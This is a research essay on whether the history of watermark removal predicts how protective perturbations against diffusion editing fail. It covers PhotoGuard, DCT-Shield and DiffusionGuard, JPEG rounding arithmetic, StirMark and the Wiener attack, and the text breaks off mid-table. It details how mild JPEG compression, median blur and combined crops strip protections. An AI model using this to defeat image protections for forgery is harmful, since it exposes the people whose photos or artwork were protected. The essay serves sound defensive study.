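# Does the history of watermark removal predict how easily image protections against diffusion editing fail?

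## What watermarks and protective perturbations do, and how to compare them

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern that an image's owner, or the company whose model generated the image, adds so that a program can recognise the image later. A protective perturbation is also a faint pattern, but its purpose is to make generative models fail when somebody tries to edit the image or imitate its style. Both are added before the image is released. They must be faint enough not to spoil the image, and they must survive later changes to the file, from routine resizing to deliberate attempts at removal.

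Engineers were already attacking and repairing image watermarks in the 1990s, while protections against diffusion models, the dominant type of image generator, appeared only around 2023. If the two techniques are similar enough, researchers should be able to use the record of broken watermarks to predict which protections will break, and how.

There is a precedent for borrowing between watermarking and adversarial machine learning. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) described attacks on machine-learning models and attacks on watermarks in common terms, and used that description to adapt a watermarking defence to decision trees, where it hindered attempts to extract the model. More recent surveys treat watermarks and protections as one family. Asnani, Yin and Liu (2026), in *Proactive Schemes*, write a single optimisation problem for the whole family, in which the added signal must do its task after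 random transformations while staying within a limit on visible change. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, found that five research communities had developed such signals largely independently, with success criteria that do not match, and they offer a template for comparing them. If x̃ is the released image and g is any processing after release, a protection succeeds when F(g(x̃)) ≠ y, where F is the unwanted pipeline and y is the output its operator wants. A watermark succeeds when V(g(x̃)) = 1, where V is a designated verifier. The watermark's owner chooses V, but a stranger chooses F, so a protection has to work against any pipeline the stranger might use.

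### Invisible watermarks and their detectors

A watermarking scheme has an embedder and a detector. The embedder takes an image and, usually, a secret key, and returns a slightly altered image. The detector takes a suspect image and the same key, and outputs whether the watermark is present. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call a watermark Δ-invisible when the distance between the original and marked images, under a chosen measure, is at most Δ.

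A watermark detector can flag an image that has no watermark or miss a watermark that is there. Because a detector that flags every image misses no watermarks, researchers set a fixed false positive rate (FPR), often 1%, which is the share of unwatermarked images flagged. They then report the true positive rate (TPR), the share of watermarked images detected. This measure is usually called TPR at fixed FPR.

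Many watermarks carry a short message, which was 32 bits long for most schemes in the experiments of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues. The detector extracts 32 bits from the suspect image and counts how many match the owner's message. In an unmarked image each bit matches by chance half the time, so the count behaves like the number of heads in 32 coin tosses. Requiring 23 matches gives a false alarm about 1% of the time; requiring only 22 would raise that to 2.5%. With a threshold of 23, the detector still finds the watermark when nine of the 32 bits are wrong. A removal attack is any processing that pushes the count below the threshold and leaves the picture usable.

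Google DeepMind's SynthID is a deployed system of this type. An encoder adds the watermark to a finished AI-generated image and a matching decoder detects it, so one system can work with any image generator (*SynthID-Image*, 2025).

### How a diffusion editor works

A diffusion model learns to make images by learning to remove noise. Training adds noise to a picture in many small steps until the picture is gone, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise added at each step. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts the noise that the network estimates.

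Stable Diffusion and its relatives do this on a compressed version of the image, which is why they go by the name of latent diffusion models. An encoder E first maps the picture x to a smaller array of numbers, the latent z₀ = E(x). Noise enters the latent step by step,

z(t+1) = a(t) · z(t) + b(t) · n(t),

where n(t) is fresh Gaussian noise and a(t) and b(t) follow a fixed schedule. The network works backwards through these steps, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

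*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) describes how a small change to this process allows editing. The editor encodes the user's photo and adds noise to its latent, rather than starting from pure noise. It then removes the noise, with a text prompt guiding every step, and the decoder produces the edited picture. To change only part of the photo, the user supplies a mask and the editor keeps the rest fixed. In the paper's running example, the model turns a photo of two men watching tennis into one of them at a wedding by keeping their heads and repainting everything else.

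Editors have changed since then. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the current open ones, including FLUX.1 Kontext, Qwen-Image-Edit and FLUX.2. These take a plain instruction such as "Make it snowy winter", shrink the photo to between 0.25 and 4 megapixels, encode it as a latent, and generate the edit from the latent and the instruction. The leading commercial editors, such as GPT-Image and Nano Banana, are closed, which is a problem for defenders because the popular protections need access to the weights of the model they are meant to stop (*MIRAGE*, 2026).

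### Computing a protective perturbation

The defender looks for a small change δ to the pixels of x that disrupts the editor. "Small" usually means that no pixel value changes by more than a budget ε. A common choice is 16 on the 0–255 scale, or 16/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Salman and colleagues' PhotoGuard has two versions, which differ in what they target.

The encoder version picks a target latent, for instance the latent of a plain gray image, and solves

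minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖², with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε.

To a person the protected photo still shows two men; to the encoder it resembles a gray rectangle, and the denoising starts from there. The diffusion version aims at the end of the pipeline instead. With f standing for the whole editing process, it solves

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖²,

with the same limit on δ, so that the finished edit comes out looking like the target.

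The standard method for both problems is projected gradient descent. The defender starts from δ = 0, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value, moves every value one fixed step in the direction that lowers the loss, and cuts back any value that has strayed outside the budget:

δ ← clip(δ − η · sign(∇L(δ)), −ε, +ε).

Salman and colleagues repeat this 200 times with a step η of 2/255. The encoder version takes little computation. The diffusion version has to backpropagate through repeated runs of the denoising network. This exhausted the memory of a 40-gigabyte graphics card, so Salman and colleagues backpropagated through only a few denoising steps.

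Protective perturbations disrupt edits because of their computed pattern, not merely their intensity. Salman and colleagues compared 60 edits of protected photos with edits of the clean photos made using the same prompts and random seeds. As a control, they also tested random noise of the same intensity. On FID, a measure of the distance between two sets of images, random noise scored 83, the encoder version 131 and the diffusion version 168. The edits made from photos with random noise looked almost unharmed. A protective perturbation is thus tuned to a particular network, called the surrogate model, and an attacker may well use a different one.

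It is unclear whether the diffusion version of PhotoGuard protects images better than the encoder version, which needs less memory. Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *DCT-Shield*, found no significant improvement from attacking the full diffusion process and concluded, in line with earlier work, that the encoder is more vulnerable. In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026), the encoder version altered edits more on one measure, while the diffusion version did slightly better on another but used nearly five times the memory (30.8 against 6.5 gigabytes). Settings also differ between papers. Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein (2023), in *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing*, worked from PhotoGuard's public notebooks and report a budget of 0.1 with 40 steps. Results reported for PhotoGuard may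 therefore reflect different perturbation strengths, so the budgets need checking before the results are compared.

### Measures that run in two directions

PSNR, or peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares two images pixel by pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it is −10 · log₁₀ of the mean squared difference, in decibels. A higher PSNR means the images are closer, and each extra 20 dB means a root-mean-square difference ten times smaller. LPIPS compares two images by the responses of a pretrained neural network and tracks perceived difference better than PSNR does; a higher LPIPS means the images differ more. FID compares whole sets of images rather than pairs.

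Papers on protection use the same measures for two comparisons. The defender wants a high PSNR between the original and protected photos, because the perturbation should be hard to see, but a low PSNR between the edits of those two photos, because the protection should make the edit go wrong. For PhotoGuard, Bala and colleagues report 28.3 dB between the photos and 12.5 dB between the edits, and both figures favor the defender.

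Even a harmless change to the input shifts what a diffusion model produces, so the scores for edits need some calibration. When Salman and colleagues added random noise to photos as a control, the resulting edits matched the clean edits at only 19.2 dB. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, compressed unprotected photos with JPEG before editing and measured 22.2 dB. In the same experiment, edits of photos protected by PhotoGuard scored 14.7 dB. The useful part of the scale therefore runs only from roughly 13 dB for a ruined edit to the low twenties for one that the protection has not affected, so a gain of three or four decibels after an attack is large.

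A deeper problem is that all these measures check how much an edit differs from the one the unprotected image would have given, not whether the edit fails. Suppose someone forging a wedding photo gets a convincing result, but with different suits and flowers. The measures count that as a success for the defender, even though the forger can still use the photo. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *SPIN* by having two vision-language models judge each edit, and they count the protection as successful only when the edit ignores the instruction or looks badly degraded. This is closer to what matters, but most of the published evidence predates it and relies on PSNR, LPIPS and FID.

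### How strong each signal is

PSNR between the original and released image puts watermarks and protections on a common scale because it depends only on the average squared change. Under a budget of 16/255, the worst case is a perturbation that moves every value by the full 16 levels, which gives a PSNR of 20 · log₁₀(255/16), or about 24 dB. Real perturbations have a somewhat higher PSNR because not every value reaches the limit. Converting PSNR back to grey levels gives the typical (root-mean-square) change per value.

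| Signal | PSNR against the original | Typical change, in grey levels | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL watermark | 41.8 dB | 2.1 | Zhao, Zhang and colleagues |
| RivaGAN watermark | 40.5 dB | 2.4 | Zhao, Zhang and colleagues |
| DwtDctSvd watermark | 39.4 dB | 2.7 | Zhao, Zhang and colleagues |
| PhotoGuard, ε = 4/255 | about 39 dB | 2.9 | Guo and colleagues |
| PhotoGuard (encoder), ε = 8/255 | 31.7 dB | 6.6 | Gu and colleagues |
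| StegaStamp watermark | 28.5 dB | 9.6 | Zhao, Zhang and colleagues |
| PhotoGuard, ε = 16/255 | 28.3 dB | 9.8 | Bala and colleagues |
| Mist protection, ε = 16/255 | 26.6 dB | 11.9 | Bala and colleagues |
| Every value moved by 16 | 24.0 dB | 16 | (calculation) |

RivaGAN and StegaStamp are both neural watermarks, but RivaGAN distorts images far less. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues note that StegaStamp visibly blurs them. At its usual budget, PhotoGuard distorts images as much as StegaStamp does, with about four times the amplitude of RivaGAN. The figures come from different sets of photos, so a difference of a decibel or so means little, but a factor of four is much larger than that. *Universal Image Immunization* reports a slightly lower PSNR for PhotoGuard, which means more distortion, at 27.2 dB for the encoder version and 26.9 dB for the diffusion version.

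Salman and colleagues chose 16/255 as an amplitude too small for people to see, but Bala and colleagues call the noise of earlier protections easily noticeable. StegaStamp's blurring at the same level gives their view some support. However, amplitude alone doesn't determine visibility. Bala and colleagues' method has a slightly lower PSNR than PhotoGuard (27.6 dB), yet people rated its images as cleaner. Some protections also need less amplitude. One method compared in *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (2025) keeps its PSNR above 46 dB, higher than any watermark in the table.

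In *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), ordinary photos passed through a diffusion model's encoder and then its decoder, with no editing in between, measured 27.2 dB against the originals. This round trip alone changes pixels about as much as PhotoGuard does. Diffusion editing evidently works despite changes of that size routinely occurring, and PhotoGuard works only because its changes point in a direction the encoder is sensitive to.

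### A signal with a reader and a signal without one

Watermarks and protections take effect in different ways, so we can't compare them by amplitude alone. A watermark's detector has the key, which lets it add up very faint evidence.

In an idealised example, an image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour channels has 786,432 values. The key is a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each value, and the embedder adds this pattern to the image with an amplitude of 1 grey level. Suppose that everything else in the image acts on the detector like independent random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The noise is too large for the watermark to be detected from any single pixel, so the detector multiplies each value by the matching entry of the key and sums the products. The watermark adds 1 to the sum for each value, or 786,432 in total. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a standard deviation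 of 10 · √786,432, or about 8,870. The watermark therefore raises the sum about 89 standard deviations above its expected value for an unmarked image.

If an attack removes 95% of the watermark's amplitude, a twentieth of a grey level per value remains, and the sum is still 4.4 standard deviations above chance. With the threshold at 2.3 standard deviations, which allows 1% false alarms, the detector would catch about 98% of such images. If the watermark has to carry a 32-bit message, each bit gets only 1/32 of the values and the margin is smaller, but the rule of 23 matching bits would still succeed about 86% of the time.

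In real photographs, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the noise cancels less completely. The key must also line up with the image. In the matched-filter detector of *Techniques for Improved Spread Spectrum Detection*, the output peaks when the pattern is perfectly aligned and is otherwise expected to be zero, so a small crop can prevent detection even when the watermark's amplitude is unchanged. Neural detectors such as StegaStamp's do not compute this sum, but the same principle applies to them. Knowing the pattern raises the signal-to-noise ratio with the square root of the number of values, so detection can succeed even after most of the signal is lost.

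A protective perturbation has no such detector. Its effect does add up over pixels in a sense, because gradient descent chooses each pixel's small change to push the encoder's output in the same direction, which is why it works better than random noise of equal amplitude. But more of a protection has to survive for it to work. A watermark's owner sets the detection threshold just above chance, while a protection has to exceed the editor's own tolerance, and no one designed the editor to be sensitive. Guo and colleagues measure how far a perturbation moves the latent, relative to the latent's length, and note that an edit breaks down only once this deviation crosses a threshold. For small perturbations, they treat the deviation as proportional to the amplitude that survives. On one of their test photos, the best perturbation moved the latent by 1.54 times its length. If 5% of that survived,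 the shift would be under 0.08. The denoising network is trained entirely to clean up disturbed latents, so it would probably absorb a shift that small and the image would most likely be unprotected, while a watermark at 5% strength would still provide weak evidence.

*Beyond User-Side Defenses* offers some support for emphasizing the role of the reader, which here is the editing model. Its method retrains the model's autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together) to respond to a particular trigger in protected images. With the model retrained, an artist can publish an image with a perturbation budget of 2/255, which measures 45.1 dB and is fainter than RivaGAN's watermark. Salman and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2023, in which developers would plant current perturbations as backdoors in future models. Both schemes make the editing model act as a detector, but they depend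 on developers' cooperation, and an attacker can avoid them by running an unmodified model.

Protective perturbations have no detector, which helps the attacker. In the threat model of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, a person removing a watermark cannot query the detector and so never learns whether they have removed enough of it. A person editing a protected photo, however, can see the result and try another setting if it looks wrong.

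### The attacker moves last

The defender chooses a surrogate model and a perturbation budget, publishes the protected image once, and cannot see or change what happens to it afterward. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues write the later steps as x_edit = Editor(P(x_protected), prompt), where the attacker picks both the editor and P. P stands for purification, which is any processing that strips a protective perturbation while keeping the image usable. It can be as simple as saving the file as a JPEG, and it need not be hostile. Someone who takes a screenshot, or whose software resizes the photo, may weaken the protection without knowing it exists.

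Protective perturbations descend from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to deceive a classifier. In research on adversarial examples, the party who perturbs the image usually moves last and can adapt to whatever filter the classifier's owner has put in place. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues stress that protection reverses this order, with the protector moving first, so findings about the robustness of adversarial examples may not apply. Salman and colleagues had suggested making PhotoGuard robust by optimising it against likely transformations in advance, but that helps only with transformations somebody anticipated, and the image stays online while new models and purifiers keep appearing. Protection also fails if one clean copy leaks. *BlurGuard* (2025) concedes that the perturbation is then useless, because an attacker will edit the clean copy instead.

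Sandoval-Segura and colleagues take the argument to its limit, reasoning that because people can still see what a protected photo shows, some function exists that recovers its content despite the perturbation, and an attacker only has to find a workable one. This seems hard to dispute as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't address how much effort an attack takes, and PhotoGuard's inventors promised only to increase that effort. The practical question is how much effort a sufficient P requires.

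Like protective perturbations, watermarks are fixed when an image is released and must withstand later attacks. But the watermark's owner keeps the detector and can improve it after release, for example by adding the ability to undo crops, without recalling any images. A protective perturbation cannot be upgraded this way.

A known result about watermarks predicts well if it gets both the outcome and the order of difficulty right for protections. The outcome is right if an attack that removes watermarks also restores editing. The order is right if whatever made some watermarks harder to remove also makes some protections harder to purify. The order is the better test, because protections might fail under nearly every attack, and then any pessimistic forecast of the outcome would come true, whatever the reasoning behind it. Pixel amplitude and the presence of a decoder predict different orders.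 If amplitude determines how well a signal survives, PhotoGuard at 16/255 should be about as hard to remove as StegaStamp and much harder than RivaGAN. If having a decoder to read the signal matters more, PhotoGuard, which has none, should be easier to remove than either of them.

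## JPEG compression, blur and rotation against PhotoGuard

The simplest early watermarks hid the owner's message in the least significant bits of an image, which change a pixel by only a grey level or so. People could not see changes that small, so someone could scramble those bits and erase the message without visibly altering the image. JPEG compression could also erase it by accident, because it saves space by discarding detail that people barely notice.

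In the mid-1990s, Ingemar Cox and colleagues at the electronics company NEC proposed putting the watermark in the parts of the image that matter most to the eye. In their patent, *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data*, they point out that smoothing away fine detail also removes a fine-grained watermark and hardly harms the picture. If the watermark is in the strong, coarse patterns that make up most of the picture, an attacker cannot destroy it without ruining the picture too.

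Their method uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad gradients to pixel-level texture. Each pattern has a coefficient giving its strength. The owner takes the 1,000 largest coefficients, leaving out the one for average brightness, draws a random number wᵢ for each from a normal distribution, and changes the coefficient xᵢ to

xᵢ′ = xᵢ · (1 + α · wᵢ).

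With α = 0.1, a typical coefficient changes by a little under a tenth. To test a suspect image, the owner compares it with the original, recovers an estimate w* of the random numbers and computes

sim(w, w*) = (w · w*) / √(w* · w*).

For an image without the watermark, this score behaves like a draw from the standard normal distribution, so a value above 5 is very unlikely. According to the patent, the watermark survived JPEG compression at a quality setting of 5 out of 100, while an earlier scheme using middle frequencies survived only down to a setting of about 50. The watermark also survived printing, photocopying and scanning.

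Small geometric distortions were a separate weakness of watermarks. *StirMark* (Kuhn, 1997) is a free test program that moves the corners of an image by small random amounts, at most 2% of the shorter side by default, and then resamples the image. It also changes colour values by up to 1.5 levels. The result looks like a careful print and scan of the original. Kuhn found that this made the watermarks of every tool he could locate more or less unreadable, especially when followed by medium-quality JPEG compression.

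Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1998), in *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems*, added a slight bending of the image and tested more schemes. Many schemes that had survived rotation, resizing or compression alone failed when the program StirMark combined these distortions. On one photo, StirMark cut the score of Cox's watermark from 21.08 to 3.74, well below the detection threshold. Another scheme, SysCoP, failed after Petitcolas and colleagues deleted some columns of pixels and duplicated others to keep the width the same.

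These distortions leave most of the watermark in the image but misalign it with the detector's pattern. With the method in Cox's patent, the owner can undo a rotation or a change of scale by matching points in the suspect image to points in the original. StirMark's bending is harder to undo because it displaces each part of the image differently. Petitcolas and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was recognising watermarks after distortion, more than inserting them.

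### What this predicts for protections

Cox's argument should also apply to protective perturbations, since it depends on where a signal sits in the image, not on what reads it. PhotoGuard limits how much each pixel value can change but not which frequencies the perturbation uses. Neighbouring pixels can therefore change in opposite directions, which produces the fine grain that compression discards. JPEG should therefore weaken PhotoGuard, and so should any blur that removes fine detail.

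The StirMark result should carry over much less well. An editor has no stored pattern to align with the image, so misalignment alone doesn't weaken a protection. When a photo of a dog is rotated, the perturbation on the dog's coat rotates with it, and the encoder still receives both together. This suggests that the protection would mostly survive rotation, even though rotation breaks watermarks.

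### The 2023 experiment

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested both predictions using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 512 by 512 pixel images. Their perturbation budget of 0.1 is about 13 grey levels if pixel values run from −1 to 1, as Stable Diffusion's encoder expects, or 25.5 if they run from 0 to 1.

The test of PhotoGuard's encoder version used a photo of a dog on grass and a prompt asking for heavy rain and muddy ground. The edit of the protected photo didn't preserve the original dog, and a front paw seemed to merge with some kind of foam. After the protected photo was saved as a JPEG at quality 65, the edit preserved the dog and resembled the one made from the clean photo. If anything, it followed the prompt better, since the rain was more prominent.

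Mild JPEG compression defeated both versions of PhotoGuard in these tests. With the encoder version, stable edits returned somewhere between quality 95 and 85. The diffusion version was tested on a different photo, keeping the subjects and repainting the rest. It lasted a little longer, with realistic backgrounds and clothing returning between quality 85 and 75.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also criticise how others had tested protections against compression. The developers of Glaze, a tool that protects artists' styles from imitation, had tried only three JPEG quality settings, all between 10 and 20. Compression that heavy can damage an image so much that a model would fail to copy the style even without protection, and the failure is then wrongly attributed to the protection. A protection can pass such a test and still fail under lighter compression, at quality 85.

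The other manipulations helped the attacker much less. Gaussian blur did not restore the dog in the edits, and wider blurs only removed more of its features. Neither rotating the protected photo by various angles nor flipping it helped. Median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, was the one partial exception. With larger neighbourhoods, the edits seemed to start retaining the original dog.

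The evidence is all example pictures, with one photo for each version of PhotoGuard, and the blur, rotation and flip tests used only the dog photo. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues computed no scores, so readers have to judge by eye whether an edit succeeded. The JPEG result is still convincing, because it is easy to see the dog disappear and return. The failures are harder to interpret, because a rotated or blurred photo may be difficult to edit even without protection, and the paper shows no edits of unprotected photos treated in the same way.

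### Why quality 85 makes a difference

JPEG first converts the red, green and blue values into one channel for brightness and two for colour, and usually halves the width and height of the colour channels. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the DCT to every block, which gives 64 coefficients per block. Finally it divides each coefficient c by a step s and rounds to a whole number:

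k = round(c / s).

When a program opens the file, it multiplies k by s, so any coefficient smaller than half a step is restored as zero. The steps are larger for finer patterns, and lowering the quality setting makes them all larger.

The size of the steps explains much of how compression affects a perturbation. Suppose the perturbation randomly moves the brightness of each pixel up or down by 16 grey levels. The DCT preserves the total squared size of the noise, so every coefficient receives noise with a standard deviation of 16. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, the entry for the finest pattern is 99. Common software scales the table to 10% at quality 95, 30% at 85, 50% at 75 and 70% at 65, so the steps for that pattern are 10, 30, 50 and 69 after rounding.

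The table below shows what rounding then does in a smooth area, where the photo's own coefficient is close to zero. It also includes noise of 10 levels, about the typical change PhotoGuard makes under its usual budget of 16.

| JPEG quality | Step for the finest pattern | Noise of 16: set to zero | Noise of 16: strength kept | Noise of 10: set to zero | Noise of 10: strength kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
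| 95 | 10 | 25% | 100% | 38% | 100% |
| 85 | 30 | 65% | 99% | 87% | 78% |
| 75 | 50 | 88% | 74% | 99% | 18% |
| 65 | 69 | 97% | 34% | over 99.9% | 1% |

A watermark detector would compute its score by multiplying each rounded noise value by the original value and adding the products. "Strength kept" is that score as a share of the score before compression. It falls more slowly than the number of surviving coefficients because rounding enlarges some of them. With a step of 30, noise of 20 becomes 30. Quality 85 therefore sets about two thirds of the stronger noise to zero but leaves its average strength almost intact, so a detector with the key would work almost as well as before. The weaker noise, which is closer to what PhotoGuard adds, keeps 78% of its strength at quality 85 but only 18% at quality 75.

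That is still later than the point where the encoder version failed, and colour probably accounts for some of the gap. PhotoGuard can change red, green and blue separately. If it changes each independently by a typical 10 levels, the changes partly cancel in the brightness channel, leaving noise of under 7 levels. JPEG keeps nearly all the strength of that noise at quality 95, but only about 29% at 85. It has already discarded three quarters of the values in the colour channels by halving their width and height. This simple model puts the drop between 95 and 85, where editing of the dog photo became possible again. It does not explain why the diffusion version withstood more compression, though the change of photo and task may have contributed.

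Coarse patterns survive compression much better. At quality 65, the smallest rounding steps in the brightness table are about 7 to 11, so coarse noise of 16 levels mostly remains. Cox's watermark is even safer because it changes the largest coefficients in proportion to their size. When α is 0.1, a coefficient of 500 typically moves by about 40, several times the rounding step. PhotoGuard also puts some of its perturbation in coarse patterns, but on the dog photo that part was not enough to stop the editor.

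Fine grain could be the perturbation's weakness even though Gaussian blur did not work. Gaussian blur multiplies the photo and the perturbation by the same factor at each frequency, so the perturbation stays just as strong relative to the detail around it. JPEG erases faint coefficients and keeps strong ones, so it can remove a perturbation from smooth areas while leaving edges sharp. Median blur also preserves edges while smoothing out small fluctuations, and it was the only blur that showed signs of restoring the dog. This explanation fits the pictures, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues caution that Gaussian blur destroys so much of the photo's content that they cannot tell from their test which frequencies matter.

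### Why geometry harms watermarks more

A detector that matches a random pattern value by value loses the watermark if the image shifts by a single pixel. StirMark's default settings can move the corners of a 512-pixel image by about ten pixels. Newer detectors can have the same problem. For example, the neural watermark VINE is lost after a crop of 0.7%.

A diffusion editor's encoder, by contrast, applies the same small filters at every position, so when the photo and its perturbation shift together, the filters respond in much the same way a few pixels further along. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that PhotoGuard survived rotations and flips because the encoder is mostly invariant to them. This invariance is less obvious than invariance to shifts, because a filter that responds to a pattern need not respond to its mirror image. PhotoGuard had not optimised the perturbation for rotated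 or flipped photos, so its apparent survival is a little surprising. There were no edits of rotated clean photos for comparison, so the editor may simply handle rotated photos badly.

### Protections that anticipate compression

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues foresaw that defenders could include JPEG in the optimisation, as researchers had already done for adversarial examples, and asked how long the two sides would want to keep answering each other. DCT-Shield, the method of Bala and colleagues, is an answer of this type. It computes the rounded JPEG coefficients k of the photo at a chosen quality and searches for changes δ to those numbers, rather than to the pixels:

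minimise ‖E(decode(k + δ))‖, with every entry of δ between −1 and +1.

Here decode turns the coefficients back into an image, and E is the editor's encoder. The limit of 1 lets a coefficient move by one whole rounding step, because a much smaller change would vanish when someone saved the image again. The method adds δ after the rounding, since rounding has no useful gradient and would stall the optimisation.

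Bala and colleagues say that an image protected at a given quality remains largely unaffected by JPEG at higher qualities. The rounding arithmetic supports this and suggests where the protection should weaken. At quality 85, one step for the finest pattern is 30% of its table entry. Compression at quality q erases an isolated change smaller than half the step at that quality, or (100 − q)% of the same entry. A one-step change made at quality 85 is therefore at risk below quality 70, and one made at 95 is at risk below 90. These thresholds apply to coefficients that are zero in the photo. Elsewhere, a change may or may not alter the rounded value, so protection should fade gradually as quality drops.

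Bala and colleagues compressed protected images at JPEG qualities 95, 85, 75 and 65, then edited them with InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows written instructions. They used LPIPS to measure how much the results differed from edits of the clean originals. Their edit benchmark has 150 images. DCT-Shield kept a higher LPIPS than PhotoGuard and the other methods across these settings. For the example edits, they used a DCT-Shield variant that works at quality 85 and changes only the brightness channel, which avoids JPEG's harsher treatment of colour. But the scores showing that DCT-Shield is less visible than the other methods come from the default variant, which uses all three channels at quality 95, so they do not establish that the variant built to withstand compression is equally hard to see.

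Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024) designed *DiffusionGuard* to protect against inpainting, or editing with a mask, where the attacker typically keeps a face. They did not optimise against JPEG. They noticed that inpainting models already produce facial details in the first denoising step, so they compute a perturbation that maximises the size of the noise predicted at that step. They also vary the mask's shape during optimisation, so the protection does not depend on the attacker drawing the same one as the defender.

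The benchmark has 42 images, mostly celebrity portraits, with ten prompts per image. One measure is CLIP directional similarity, which checks whether the image changed in the direction the prompt described. A lower score means a less successful edit, which is what the defender wants. The scores below are for the mask used during optimisation, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Edits of unprotected photos scored 24.40.

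| Treatment of the protected photo | PhotoGuard | DiffusionGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.17 | 18.95 |
| Crop and resize | 22.39 | 21.24 |
| AdverseCleaner (a filter for removing perturbations) | 23.33 | 22.10 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 23.44 | 21.61 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 23.76 | 22.74 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 23.86 | 23.45 |
| JPEG, quality 65 | 23.92 | 23.51 |

DiffusionGuard stays ahead of PhotoGuard in every row but loses most of its effect under compression, although Choi and colleagues describe it as remaining effective after noise removal. Before compression, it lowered the score by 5.45 points. About half of that reduction remains at quality 90, and about a sixth at quality 65. PhotoGuard loses about 70% of its smaller effect at quality 90, which is consistent with the dog photo. With masks that the defender had not used, DiffusionGuard no longer leads at quality 65, where it scores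 23.53 and Mist, another protection in the comparison, scores 23.50.

ImageReward, another of their measures, estimates how much people would like an edit, given its quality and its match to the prompt. Edits of clean photos scored −1.365, and DiffusionGuard lowered this to −1.807. But after JPEG compression at quality 80, edits of photos protected by DiffusionGuard scored −1.292, slightly better than edits of the clean ones. The rain in the dog image also became more prominent after compression. JPEG itself may raise the score, and separating that effect from the loss of protection would require edits of compressed, unprotected photos.

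Cropping and resizing damaged both protections less than any JPEG setting did, as the argument about alignment predicts. But the same caution applies here, because cropping lowered ImageReward for every protection tested. Cropping can hardly have strengthened the perturbations, so it probably made the photos harder to edit well, which would make the protections look stronger than they are. Bala and colleagues ran a similar test, cutting 64 pixels from each edge of a 512-pixel image and enlarging the rest, and DCT-Shield again did better than its rivals. That crop removes 44% of the picture, enough to defeat many watermark detectors unless they could realign the image.

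These tests applied only one manipulation to each protected photo, whereas StirMark defeated watermarks by combining manipulations that the schemes could survive individually. Combinations are a particular risk for DCT-Shield because its changes align with the 8-by-8 blocks of the original file. Cropping or resizing shifts the picture relative to those blocks, so saving it as a JPEG afterwards no longer rounds the coefficients that the defender adjusted. Saving a screenshot of a resized photo as a JPEG produces this combination.

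## Fitting the added signal to the image's frequency spectrum

Bala and colleagues designed DCT-Shield around JPEG, so an attacker can use something other than JPEG. A more general defence would resist a whole class of attacks. In *Power-Spectrum Condition for Energy-Efficient Watermarking* (2002), Su and Girod derived the best defence for watermarks against linear filters, which multiply each frequency in an image by a fixed factor. They first presented the result in 1999, when engineers still disagreed about where in the spectrum a watermark belonged. Cox and colleagues wanted it in the strongest components of the picture. Others preferred the middle frequencies, as a compromise between keeping the watermark hard to see and helping it survive compression, and some argued for high frequencies, where people are less likely to notice changes.

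Su and Girod responded by spreading the watermark over the frequencies in the same proportions as the image itself. About 25 years later, *BlurGuard* shaped protective perturbations in nearly the same way. Its method seems to have been developed independently, since none of the paper's 102 references is to Su and Girod, although it does mention newer low-frequency watermarks such as VINE.

### The Wiener attack

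An image's power spectrum describes how much of its variation lies at each spatial frequency, from broad gradients to pixel-level texture. In photographs, power falls roughly as 1/f², so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power.

In Su and Girod's model, the released image is y = x + w, where x is the original and w is a random watermark independent of it. Let X(f) and W(f) be their power at frequency f. The attacker knows both spectra but not the secret key, and so has to estimate w from y. The best linear estimate, known as the Wiener filter, keeps this fraction of y at each frequency:

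H(f) = W(f) / (X(f) + W(f)).

The attacker then multiplies the estimate ŵ by a chosen gain γ and subtracts it:

attacked image = y − γ · ŵ.

With γ = 1, the filtered image is as close to the original, in mean squared error, as this kind of filtering can make it. A larger γ damages the image more but lowers the score of the simple detector, which sums the products of image and secret pattern. One particular value of γ brings the expected score to zero. Su and Girod proved that, for any expected score the attacker wants to reach, this attack damages the image less than any other linear filter, with or without added noise.

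The owner should therefore make the watermark as hard to estimate as possible. At each frequency, the filter fails to recover X·W/(X + W) of the watermark's power. Adding a little more watermark power there increases this amount at the rate 1/(1 + W/X)², which depends only on the ratio of watermark to image. If the ratio differs between two frequencies, the owner gains by moving power to the one where it is lower. No further gain is possible once the ratio is the same everywhere:

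W(f) = c · X(f), for some constant c.

Su and Girod call this the power-spectrum condition. Cox's watermark comes close to meeting this condition within the 1,000 coefficients it uses, because it changes each coefficient in proportion to its size. Su and Girod's theorem thus supports Cox's argument for marking strong components.

### An example with two frequency bands

Suppose an image has only two bands, a coarse one with power 100 and a fine one with power 1, and the owner can add a watermark with a total power of 2. The owner could put 1 in each band or split the power 100 to 1, matching the image.

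| | Even split | Proportional split |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark power, coarse and fine | 1 and 1 | 1.98 and 0.02 |
| Fraction H in the coarse band | 1% | 1.9% |
| Fraction H in the fine band | 50% | 1.9% |
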